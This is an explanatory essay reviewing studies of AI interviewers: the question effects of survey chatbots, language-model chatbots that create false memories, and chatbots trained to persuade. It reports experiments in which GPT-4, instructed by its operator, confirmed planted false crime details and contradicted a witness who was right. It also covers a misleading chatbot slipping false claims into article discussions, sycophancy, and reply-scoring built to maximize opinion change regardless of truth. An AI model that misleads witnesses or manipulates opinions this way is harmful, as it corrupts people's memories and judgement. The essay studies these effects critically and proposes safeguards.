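*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) includes the full system prompt for its AI interviewer. The prompt gives the model a role, a subject and an opening question, followed by advice taken from a sociology handbook. The model should let people bring up topics themselves, ask for concrete events and examples, find out why people hold their views, and avoid implying that it expects any particular view. It should ask one question at a time and never suggest a possible answer. Within these limits, the model writes its own follow-up questions, and the system does not calculate how useful each one would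 be.

The ban on suggesting answers makes interviews somewhat less efficient, because a good yes/no question has to name a possibility. But it lets people mention things the researchers would have left off a list. When Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer asked 466 Americans what made their lives meaningful, pets came up about as often as religion and spirituality. People also wrote 142% more words to the interviewer than others did in ordinary text boxes.

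#### Comparison with human interviewers

Geiecke and Jaravel asked doctoral students in sociology to grade 20 of the AI's text interviews, with two students grading each one. The students compared the AI with human experts, imagining that the experts had to use the same text chat. A grade of 1 matched the worst expert, 3 the average and 5 the best. The average grade was 2.95, and no interview received a 5.

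In a later comparison, four doctoral students or recent graduates also conducted interviews, some face to face and some by text chat. Eight graders read transcripts without knowing which kind of interview each came from. They graded each transcript twice, once relative to an expert using text chat and once relative to an expert interviewing face to face.

| Interviewer | Grade relative to a text-chat expert | Grade relative to a face-to-face expert |
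|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the AI did better than humans typing in a chat window is stronger when the AI used voice (3.9 against 2.8) than when it used text. The graders also read only transcripts, so they would have missed some of the ways a face-to-face interviewer may have put someone at ease.

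### What follow-up questions add

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues tested whether a single follow-up question could improve an ordinary web survey. They randomly assigned 1,800 people to three groups. One group took a standard survey. In the second, a chatbot sorted each written answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. In the third, the chatbot asked for more detail or a clearer answer. They limited the chatbot to one follow-up per survey question because earlier research had found that people stop answering when they get too many follow-ups.

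Answers became more detailed and informative, but people enjoyed the survey slightly less. The confirmation questions also caused some errors, because people tend to agree with what an interviewer proposes. If someone writes about rent and the chatbot asks whether their main concern is the economy, they may say yes even if they meant housing, which can make the wrong category look confirmed.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied longer interviews, about ten minutes each, on migration policy in Germany. They assigned people to speak with the interviewer, type to it or choose between the two. People used an average of 609 words when speaking and 300 when typing. Typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange, which suggests people were getting tired.

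The interviews showed differences that a standard survey would have missed. Supporters of two German parties, the centre-left SPD and the pro-business FDP, had fairly similar views on how far to restrict immigration (5.2 and about 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 11). But social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters.

People who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as a standard survey on most points, and said it captured their views better. Many still said they would prefer a standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. The ratings cover only 571 of the 1,039 people who started. The researchers could not match about a quarter to their survey answers because participants had to copy an identification number by hand. Others gave up, most often when they had been told to use voice.

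Participants in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also differed in how they felt about being interviewed by a machine. Some felt less judged than they might have with a human interviewer, while others found it strange.

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Barari and colleagues used a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the other two teams mainly used versions of GPT-4o. Newer models should be able to conduct better interviews, but switching to one does not guarantee better results. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with the prompt they had developed for GPT-4o, the interviewer lost focus and asked so many follow-up questions that the interviews became much too long.

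### Interviews with 80,508 people

The largest set of AI interviews comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It first tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part over one week, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed set of questions and wrote follow-ups based on the replies. Anthropic says Claude drafts the question lists for such interviews and researchers revise them. Claude also sorted the answers into categories.

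In one of the fixed questions, Claude asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Many began with work, such as automating their emails. When Claude then asked what this would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families. Anthropic classified 18.8% of people as mainly wanting to do better work and 11.1% as mainly wanting free time.

The follow-up may have uncovered what these people wanted all along, or it may have encouraged them to come up with a nobler reason than getting through their emails. We can't tell which without a comparison group that didn't get the follow-up. The percentages also describe volunteers who already used Claude, so they can't represent the public in 159 countries.

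Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object to calling AI interviews qualitative research. They argue that an AI interviewer carries out fixed instructions, while a human responds to tone, manner and things left unsaid. The AI also has no personal experiences to share. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more openly about debt with an interviewer who did too. A human researcher can also consider how their background affected the conversation and tell readers about it, which a model can't do.

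The point about fixed instructions is the weakest of these, since a general instruction to follow up on unclear answers can produce a different conversation with every person. The point about shared experience is stronger, because graders who read a transcript can't see what someone would have told a different interviewer. But some people say more when no human is listening, as Gale Lucas and colleagues found with their virtual interviewer.

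Cotter and colleagues also complain that Anthropic did not specify the instructions behind the follow-up questions in this study. Anthropic could easily fix this by publishing them. Geiecke and Jaravel published theirs, so readers can judge whether the wording might have pushed people toward certain answers.

### When being asked changes an opinion

The calculation of expected information gain assumes that the truth stays the same during questioning. This is reasonable when the questions are about a faulty washing machine, but asking someone about an opinion may change it. A question effect is a change in opinion caused by the asking alone, without any argument. A question like "Why do you think that?" may be enough to cause one, even though it isn't misleading like the questions that can distort a memory.

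In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,243 people in the United States in December 2024, a month after the presidential election. They asked participants about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally if they met certain requirements, and about raising tariffs on imports. Participants answered on seven-point scales, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups.

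| Group | What happened for each policy |
|---|---|
| Scale only | Rated the policy |
| Scale, then "why" | Rated it, then answered one fixed question: "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Scale, then AI | Rated it, then explained their view to an AI interviewer |
| AI, then scale | Talked to the AI interviewer, then rated it |
| AI only | Talked to the AI interviewer |

The AI had instructions to find out people's reasons, ask no more than three follow-up questions, and avoid leading questions or putting words in people's mouths. After the interview, everyone answered questions about their personality and politics and then rated both policies. The researchers compared these ratings with the first ones to see whether people had changed their minds, except in the group that had given no first rating.

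#### Longer answers with more reasons

People who talked to the AI wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than those who answered the fixed "why" question, so their answers were more than twice as long. They also gave, on average, 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The average reason on the researchers' list appeared in 24% of AI interviews and 14% of answers to the fixed question.

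The whole survey took a median of about 14 minutes when the AI interview came first, compared with under 7 minutes for the scale alone. Satisfaction barely differed, even though everyone received the same $3. The researchers estimated that the AI cost less than one cent per interview.

#### Changes in the ratings

People who talked to the AI before rating anything were more supportive of letting immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), or about 6% of the scale's range. There was no such effect on tariffs. The reason for the shift on immigration is unclear, partly because this group also saw an extra sentence asking them to summarize their thoughts now that they had discussed the issue.

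The result that got the most attention is about people who rated the policies first and then explained themselves. Some people change their answer when they see the same question twice, so the comparison group is the one that only used the scale.

| Compared with the scale-only group | Scale, then "why" | Scale, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| More people changed their immigration rating | 6 pp (2 to 11) | 13 pp (9 to 18) |
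| More people changed their tariff rating | 3 pp (−1 to 7) | 8 pp (4 to 11) |
| Immigration ratings moved away from the middle | 0.057 steps (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 steps (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Tariff ratings moved away from the middle | 0.024 steps (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 steps (0.02 to 0.090) |

The last two rows show polarization. Austin and colleagues use the word to mean that someone moves toward either end of the scale, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree", not that people become hostile to the other side.

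The shift of 0.064 steps was small, equivalent to one person in 16 moving one step outward while everyone else stayed put, or about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the extra changes must also have cancelled each other out. If the additional 13% of people who changed their immigration rating each moved one step, about three moved outward for every one who moved inward. The tariff result may be even less certain than it looks, because its interval is oddly lopsided and the lower limit could be a misprint.

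It is doubtful that the AI contributed to this polarization. On immigration, one fixed "why" question moved ratings toward the extremes almost exactly as much as a conversation with follow-ups did. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), a summary by IDEA at The Ohio State University, where several of the researchers work, says that the AI interview "actively shaped the opinions it was measuring". That may be true, but the summary's account of the polarization leaves out the similar result for the fixed question. There is better evidence that the AI made people more likely to change their rating at all, since the conversation increased the number who did so by about twice as much as the fixed question did.

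#### Did the interviewer argue with people?

If the AI had argued with people, the changes would be due to persuasion rather than the questions. The researchers used a language model to check the transcripts and found that about half of the interviews broke the instructions in some way. Over 95% of these had double-barrelled questions, which ask two things at once. Such questions are a flaw, since almost 40% of people answered only one part, but they don't involve arguing with people.

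The model also flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their views in about 5%. On closer reading, many of the cases flagged as pushback were only requests for an example or more detail. Persuasion by the AI is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, and it can't explain any of the movement after the fixed question.

However, the instructions were not perfectly neutral, because they also told the AI to find out whether people were open to counterarguments that might change their minds. Being asked about this might lead someone to think of counterarguments or to hold their view more firmly.

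### Why explaining an opinion might strengthen it

One explanation is that people often answer surveys quickly, and having to explain an answer makes them think it through for the first time. Some then discover that they feel more strongly than they had realized. But careful thought should also bring up points on the other side and lead some people to moderate their views. The shift toward stronger views suggests that this kind of balanced reflection was not the main cause, though it doesn't rule it out.

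Self-justification would move answers outward more directly. Someone who has just selected "agree" may want to appear consistent, so they defend the answer and end up convincing themselves. To test this, researchers would need to compare people who explain themselves before committing to an answer with people who explain themselves afterwards. The study had a group that talked to the AI first, but those people had no earlier rating to compare with their later one. They had also already committed themselves by telling the AI what they thought in reply to its opening question.

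Another possible explanation is that people remember one-sided reasons, even if they feel no urge to defend themselves. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions based on whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who is asked why they support tariffs thinks of factories and jobs, and these are still fresh in their mind when they are asked about tariffs again. If they had been asked about the drawbacks, they might have thought of higher prices just as easily.

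If one-sided memories caused people's views to shift, those who gave more reasons should have shifted further. The AI interview produced many more reasons than the fixed question, but views on immigration shifted hardly any further. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the intervals are wide enough to allow for a real difference. The researchers also built their lists of reasons from those that supporters and opponents gave for their own positions, so the counts don't show how often people raised points against their own side.

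The design can separate the effect of explaining an opinion from the effect of seeing the same question twice, and it can compare a fixed question with a conversation. To separate the three explanations, a new experiment could randomly assign people to give reasons for or against their own view. If one-sided recall is the explanation, people who give reasons against their view should become more moderate. If they became more extreme instead, self-justification would be more likely, since they would probably be rebutting the reasons as they listed them.

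Other evidence suggests that answering questions often changes people's views little or not at all. Austin and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Jack Blumenau in which giving reasons had limited effects on political attitudes. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4's questions had changed what people preferred. But their comparison group had written a paragraph about their preferences. Both groups had therefore put their views into words, so the comparison would have missed any effect of doing so.

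### Which answer is the true one

Someone may rate a policy "agree", explain why, and then rate it "strongly agree". Zaller's theory suggests that people put their opinions together when someone asks. If so, both answers are genuine and show what the same person thinks under different conditions. If people instead have settled opinions before they are asked, one of the answers must be a mistake, perhaps because the first was careless or the interview distorted the second.

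Researchers then have to choose the answer that suits their purpose. Most people vote without first explaining themselves to an interviewer, so the first answer probably better predicts how they would vote in an election next week. The later answer may better predict what people would think after a public debate, but only if the debate, like the interview, led them to consider mostly their own side.

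A follow-up study could test whether people's answers before or after an AI interview better predict what they go on to do. Austin and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't contact people again. The economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland did follow up on AI interviews about investing, and according to Geiecke and Jaravel, what people said predicted their choices in another survey eight months later. This shows that the interviews captured something lasting, but not that answers given after an interview are better than those given before.

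The safest order for pollsters is to ask the fixed question first and the AI's questions afterwards. The first answer then remains comparable with older polls, and pollsters can still learn the reasons behind it from the interview. They should not treat answers to any later question on the same subject as ordinary survey answers, because respondents will have just spent several minutes explaining their views.

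## How leading questions from a chatbot create false memories

Even a neutral interview can shift someone's opinion, and a leading question can change what they remember seeing. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened in a materially different way. People with false memories believe them, so a witness may honestly testify to a detail that first came from an interviewer.

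### Why questions can change a memory

In 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people rebuild an event each time they recall it, filling the gaps with what they would expect, rather than replaying a recording that has only faded. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer* describes how he asked people to retell an unfamiliar Native American folk tale several times. With each retelling, their versions moved closer to what was normal in their own culture.

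If people reconstruct their memories, details from a question can become part of what they remember. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed" and 32 with "contacted".

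The verb might have changed only the students' guesses, not their memories, so in a second experiment the researchers waited a week and asked students whether they had seen any broken glass in the film, which showed none. Of the 50 students who had heard "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked to estimate the speed. "Smashed" suggests a violent crash, and broken glass is consistent with that.

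Elizabeth Loftus went on to test presuppositions like the one in the question about the robber's gun. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), she showed people a film and asked some of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, though the film had no barn. A week later, about 17% of them remembered seeing one, compared with 3% of those whose question hadn't mentioned it. The question was about speed, so people had little reason to check whether the barn was real. Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that hiding a falsehood in a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

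When misleading information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it, psychologists call this the misinformation effect. They disagree about how it works. The new information may overwrite the old memory or blend with it. Both may remain in memory, leaving the person unsure which came from the event and which from the question. Or the person may never have noticed the original detail and may accept the version they were given.

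In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza tested whether misleading information overwrites the original memory. Their participants saw a man with a hammer, and some later read that it was a screwdriver. When asked to choose between a hammer and a wrench, the misled participants did about as well as the others. They should have done worse if reading about the screwdriver had erased their memory of the hammer. This suggests that a better interview can sometimes recover the original detail, although a witness who says "screwdriver" in court has given wrong evidence whether or not the original memory survives.

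### A simulated police interview

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could cause the misinformation effect. They recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store, which viewers could not pause. Everyone then played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes to put some time between the video and what followed.

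The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of 50. The control group had no interview. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes/no questions, five of which contained false details. For example, one question was about a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had come on foot. Another was about a robber's tattoo, although none of them had one.

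One group answered the questions in an online survey. Two more groups answered them in a chat with what the researchers called an "AI police chatbot". For the first of these, the chatbot followed a script and moved on to the next question whatever the person said. For the second, it used GPT-4 to comment on every answer, and the researchers instructed it in the system prompt to treat the five false details as true.

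When someone accepted that there had been a car, this generative chatbot told them they were correct. It repeated that a camera had been there, said the camera had probably filmed the car and possibly the robbers' faces, and praised the person's attention to detail. Someone else doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that their answer did not match the records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and the person later reported having seen one.

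After another break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). The researchers counted an answer of 5 or more about a planted detail as a false memory. They repeated the test a week later with the 194 people who came back.

| Group | False memories out of five | Share of the five details | Share one week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 10.8% | 20.4% |
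| Survey | 1.08 | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average share of the five planted details that people in the generative group remembered falsely (1.82 ÷ 5 = 0.364). The paper sometimes wrongly describes it as the share of users who were misled.

The share of people with at least one false memory must have been much higher. If only a few people had them, each would have needed several to bring the average up to 1.82, and the scores would have varied more than they did. With an average of 1.82 and a standard deviation of 1.24, the lowest possible share is:

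1.82² ÷ (1.82² + 1.24²) ≈ 68%

Some of these people would have made mistakes anyway, since even the control group falsely remembered about one detail in ten.

#### One week later

The generative group had almost exactly as many false memories after a week as on the first day. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from a chatbot may be especially stable. But the control group's false memories almost doubled in the same week, so the difference between the two groups shrank by more than a third:

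36.4 − 10.8 = 25.6 points on the first day

36.8 − 20.4 = 16.4 points a week later

The first memory test may have caused some of this increase. It asked everyone about the planted details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. People in the control group would have first learned of the tattoo from that question, and a week later some may have remembered it as part of the video.

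The generative chatbot's lead over the survey also fell, from 14.8 points to 7.6. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −1 to 17 points for the later difference. After a week, people interviewed by the chatbot clearly had more false memories than people who had no interview, but not clearly more than people who took a survey with the same misleading questions.

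#### Confidence

The researchers also measured how sure people were of their false memories. An answer of 5 scored 1, a 6 scored 2 and a 7 scored 3. The average was 1.02 in the generative group, 0.84 in the survey group, 0.81 in the scripted chatbot group and 0.48 in the control group. A week later, it was 1.12 in the generative group, 0.79 in the scripted chatbot group and 0.68 in the control group.

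The generative chatbot may have doubled average confidence in false memories simply by giving more people a false memory. A false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people with no false memories counted as zero. The average therefore depends on both how many people had false memories and how sure they were of them. Confidence in true memories hardly differed between the groups.

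Participants with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, but so did participants with more experience of AI in general, which is hard to explain. Age, gender and education, the three factors the researchers had named in advance, made no significant difference.

### How much of the effect came from the language model

Comparing the four groups shows roughly where the 25.6 points on the first day came from. The largest part, 10.8 points, came from misleading questions in an ordinary survey, which needed no language model and were like the ones Loftus asked in the 1970s. Asking them through a scripted police chatbot added another 5.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's comments added the last 9.6 (p = 0.04).

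Human interviewers can create false memories too. In *Interviewing witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza and colleagues showed adults a video, then made them invent answers to questions about things that had not happened in it. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers as correct and responded to others with a neutral "OK". A week later, participants remembered some of their inventions as real. They were more likely to do so, and more confident, when the interviewer had confirmed the answer.

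Warning people after a misleading interview may not undo its effect on their memory. In two experiments, Rich et al. found that confirming feedback led witnesses to include invented events when they told the story in their own words a week later, even when the researchers had warned them that the interview was misleading.

GPT-4 confirmed answers, repeated the false details and added new ones, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these. It also had no group that talked to GPT-4 with neutral instructions, so it shows what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to confirm false details, but not what language models do by default.

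There was also no human interviewer to compare the chatbot with. A police officer might have misled people more, because an officer in the room has more authority. But people may expect a computer to have accurate records, so an officer might have misled them less. Informal conversation can also distort memory. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (2024) describes how a witness who saw a gray coat may testify that it was brown after another witness says so.

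Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, helped make people confident. But their chatbot also contradicted people who correctly doubted the tattoo, whereas an ordinary sycophantic chatbot would probably have agreed with them. An ordinary sycophantic chatbot might still confirm a mistake that a witness brings up, even without a malicious operator.

In the experiment, no one would go to prison because of a wrong answer, so participants had less reason than real witnesses to admit that they were unsure. But real witnesses may be frightened, may see the event only briefly, and often go through several interviews, all of which make them more open to suggestion.

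The experiment also doesn't show whether a chatbot could plant a memory of something important in a person's own life, though human researchers have done so. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, which Chan and colleagues describe, Loftus's team convinced 25% of participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. In a recent replication with more participants, the figure was 35%.

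### False details in an ordinary discussion

Many people discuss articles and documents with chatbots, while few will be interviewed by a police chatbot. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) studied this more common use with 180 people. Each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain.

After a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 36. One group did nothing else before the final questions. Two groups read a GPT-4o summary of the article, which was honest for one group and contained some false information for the other. The last two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, also GPT-4o, which was honest with one group and misleading with the other. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten were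 about real points and five about false ones, and "unsure" was an option.

People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recognized the fewest real points. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that they were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. An anonymous blog post about the experiment, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, reports that their rate of false memories was 2.92 times that of the group that only read the article.

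The blog post also gives an example of the chatbot introducing false information. While discussing shop security, the chatbot mentioned rumors that government grants for small shops were really a way to pay for surveillance, then asked what the person thought about balancing security and privacy. As with Loftus's barn, the question drew attention away from the false detail. Someone could answer at length without asking whether the article had mentioned such rumors.

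Unlike the robbery study, this experiment included an honest chatbot. False information caused more false memories in a conversation than in a summary, and talking to the honest chatbot did not cause a comparable rise.

Whether a misleading summary had any effect is less certain. It increased false memories according to the paper's abstract, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The conversation may also have had a larger effect than the summary because it took longer or returned to the false claims several times, rather than because it was a dialogue.

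The test came soon after the conversation, and participants had no personal interest in the articles. Outside an experiment, someone who cared about the subject could reread the article or look at another source. But people often use a chatbot to avoid reading the original, so they have no memory of it to compare with the chatbot's version.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), members of the same MIT group showed 200 people photographs and later showed them either the same photographs or versions altered with AI. According to the MIT Media Lab, people who saw AI-generated videos made from edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in those recollections. Many chatbots can now produce images, so a misleading chatbot could illustrate the false details it suggests.

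### Interviewing witnesses without leading them

Chatbots can also help people remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested a prototype that asks witnesses a fixed series of questions soon after an event. The questions follow police guidance in England and Wales, and ChatCharlie is not a language model. Ninety people watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third answered ChatCharlie's questions and a third answered similar questions from a person. The remaining third had no early interview.

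A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth. People who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those who had an early in-person interview and 38.2 for those who had no early interview. The difference between the chatbot and in-person groups was not significant. Recalling an event soon afterwards helps people remember it, and neutral questions prompt that recall without suggesting anything false.

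The evidence on invented details is less clear. According to the paper's text, both kinds of early interview reduced them, but its table shows an average of 0.87 invented details after an early interview with ChatCharlie, 1.63 after one with a human and 0.73 after no early interview. Participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy, so an interviewer can't rely on it to identify false memories.

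#### Which questions are safest

Much of the research on how to question witnesses comes from interviews with children, who are especially open to suggestion. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, describe five types of question. For a robbery, they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
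| Open invitation | "Tell me everything you saw." | The longest and most accurate answers |
| Invitation using the witness's words | "You mentioned a man at the door. Tell me more about him." | More detail on one subject |
| Specific question | "What was he wearing?" | Shorter but generally accurate answers |
| Closed question | "Was his jacket black or brown?" | Very short answers and more guessing |
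| Suggestive question | "Which arm was his tattoo on?" | The highest risk of false details |

Interviewers should start with the question types at the top of the table, use closed questions only for necessary details they can't get otherwise, and avoid suggestive questions. Yes/no questions are therefore a poor choice for witnesses, even though they work best for finding a fault in a washing machine.

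#### Whether language models follow the rules

Sun and colleagues compared ChatGPT-3.5 with untrained university students in interviews with 78 children aged six to eight, who had just watched a short video. An assistant typed in the children's answers and read ChatGPT's questions aloud. The model and the students received almost the same instructions, including to always try to use open questions. Even so, 63% of the model's questions were closed, compared with 58% of the students', and only one of the model's questions was fully open.

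The children gave ChatGPT fewer false details in total than they gave the students, but ChatGPT asked only about half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. ChatGPT and the students elicited about the same number of distinct correct details, so ChatGPT was more efficient but not clearly less suggestive.

In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, interview 16 simulated children, some with a history of abuse to disclose. They told the model never to ask leading questions. It asked an average of 17.7 questions of types that interviewers should avoid. Professionals who had received feedback on earlier practice interviews asked 6.8, while those without feedback asked 14.5, which was not significantly different from the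 model.

These questions include repeated, overlong and irrelevant ones as well as leading ones. GPT-4 got few false details from the simulated children (0.4 per interview) but also few relevant ones (1.6, compared with 5.4 for the professionals who received feedback). It went off topic easily. When one simulated child changed the subject to anime, the model asked which kind, and the conversation moved to the penguins in *Madagascar*.

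GPT-4 did much better when it only had to write the next question for an excerpt from a real interview. It used an open invitation 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for people with a background in psychology. It could therefore write good questions one at a time but had trouble doing so throughout a conversation with a reluctant child. Newer models may be better at this, but an operator would need to test them in full interviews to find out.

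#### What an operator can do

The generative police chatbot was designed to make two basic mistakes, mentioning details that the witness had not brought up and judging the witness's answers. As Loftus told The Atlantic, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them". A chatbot for witnesses should accept "I don't know" and respond to every answer with the same neutral reply, such as "Thank you. What happened next?" Even praise for a correct answer can be a problem, because a witness who gets no praise for the next answer may think it was wrong.

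Operators can also withhold the case file from the chatbot. A model that has not received a suspect's description can't pass it on to the witness, although it may still invent details or guess them from similar crimes. A second program could check each question before the witness sees it and block any that contain a detail the witness has not mentioned. GPT-4's good results with single questions suggest that a language model could do this, but neither team tested it.

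A chatbot can save every question and answer automatically, whereas an officer at a crime scene may write down only a summary. If a witness later describes a tattoo, a defense lawyer could search the transcript to see whether the tattoo first came up in a question or an answer.

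## Why conversation with a chatbot changes opinions

In a study by Austin and colleagues, explaining their views on immigration made people's ratings about 1 point more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot that argues for one side can move opinions by around 10 points in a single conversation.

A chatbot may change people's opinions by tailoring its arguments to their age, politics or worries. Larger models may argue better than smaller ones, and developers can train a model specifically to persuade. Rapport may also win people over, since a chatbot is patient, polite and often flattering. Or people may be persuaded mainly by the information, because a chatbot can produce dozens of relevant facts in a few minutes.

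Who could benefit from persuasive chatbots depends on what makes them persuasive. If tailoring messages to each person mattered most, the personal information that chatbots collect would be a powerful tool for changing opinions. Whoever controls the largest models would have the advantage if model size mattered most.

### An experiment with 707 political issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest test of these explanations. Its three online experiments in Britain tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The reported 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once.

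Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved their opinions by 6 to 7 points. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 3 to 4 points more than the message did. About two-thirds of the effect therefore came from arguments that people could have read in a message.

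The researchers also randomly varied which model people talked to, its instructions, whether it had extra training and whether it had information about the person. This let them estimate how much each factor contributed.

### Larger models and training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used in its initial training, when it learns to predict text. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to the model's effect on people's opinions.

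The further training developers use to shape a model's behavior can matter more than the model's size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, moved them by 8.6. The newer version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 did, though both were probably much larger.

OpenAI had not released the newer GPT-4o as a persuasion tool. To see what deliberate training could do, the researchers tried two methods. In the first, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move, given everything that had been written so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies. If c is the conversation so far and S(c, r) is the predicted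 change after reply r, the system sent the reply with the highest score:

best reply = the r that maximizes S(c, r)

This procedure optimizes only the predicted change of opinion, so being true or useful doesn't raise a reply's score unless it makes the reply more convincing to people.

Imitation made no significant difference. Scoring raised the effect of two openly available Llama models by 2.3 points, from 7.3 points, making them about 32% more persuasive. It raised the effect of commercial models such as GPT-4.5 by only 0.6 points, from 9.8 points, or about 6%. The figure of up to 51% in the paper's abstract is the largest gain from training, not a typical one.

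The commercial models may have gained less because their drafts were too similar. If the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 drafts will be about 1.6 points better than the average one. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, even a scoring model that always picks the best draft will gain only about 0.3 points.

Training may still matter a lot for people with few resources. With scoring, the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor them.

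### Tailoring arguments to the person

Giving the chatbot information about the person added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, none of which added more than 1 point. The simplest gave the chatbot the person's first rating and their explanation of it. The other two also used information such as age, gender, education and party during training.

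Tailoring arguments to individuals can help a lot only if people respond very differently to the same argument. If the best case for a new railway persuades both a young socialist and a retired conservative, a chatbot gains little by adapting it to each of them.

Studies disagree on whether tailoring a message to its recipient makes it more persuasive. According to the research review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but large studies have found that tailoring adds little to a strong general argument. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money for charity in one study but not in another.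 In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones. Anyone who tailors messages to inferred attributes runs this risk, because models often guess people's age and gender wrongly.

These experiments mostly tested information the model had before it started arguing. Every chatbot in the Science paper could also respond to what people typed during the conversation. Knowing someone's age may help little even if answering their objections helps a lot.

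### Rapport and flattery

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. In the basic version, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or use deep canvassing, which means asking about someone's views and listening before making any argument.

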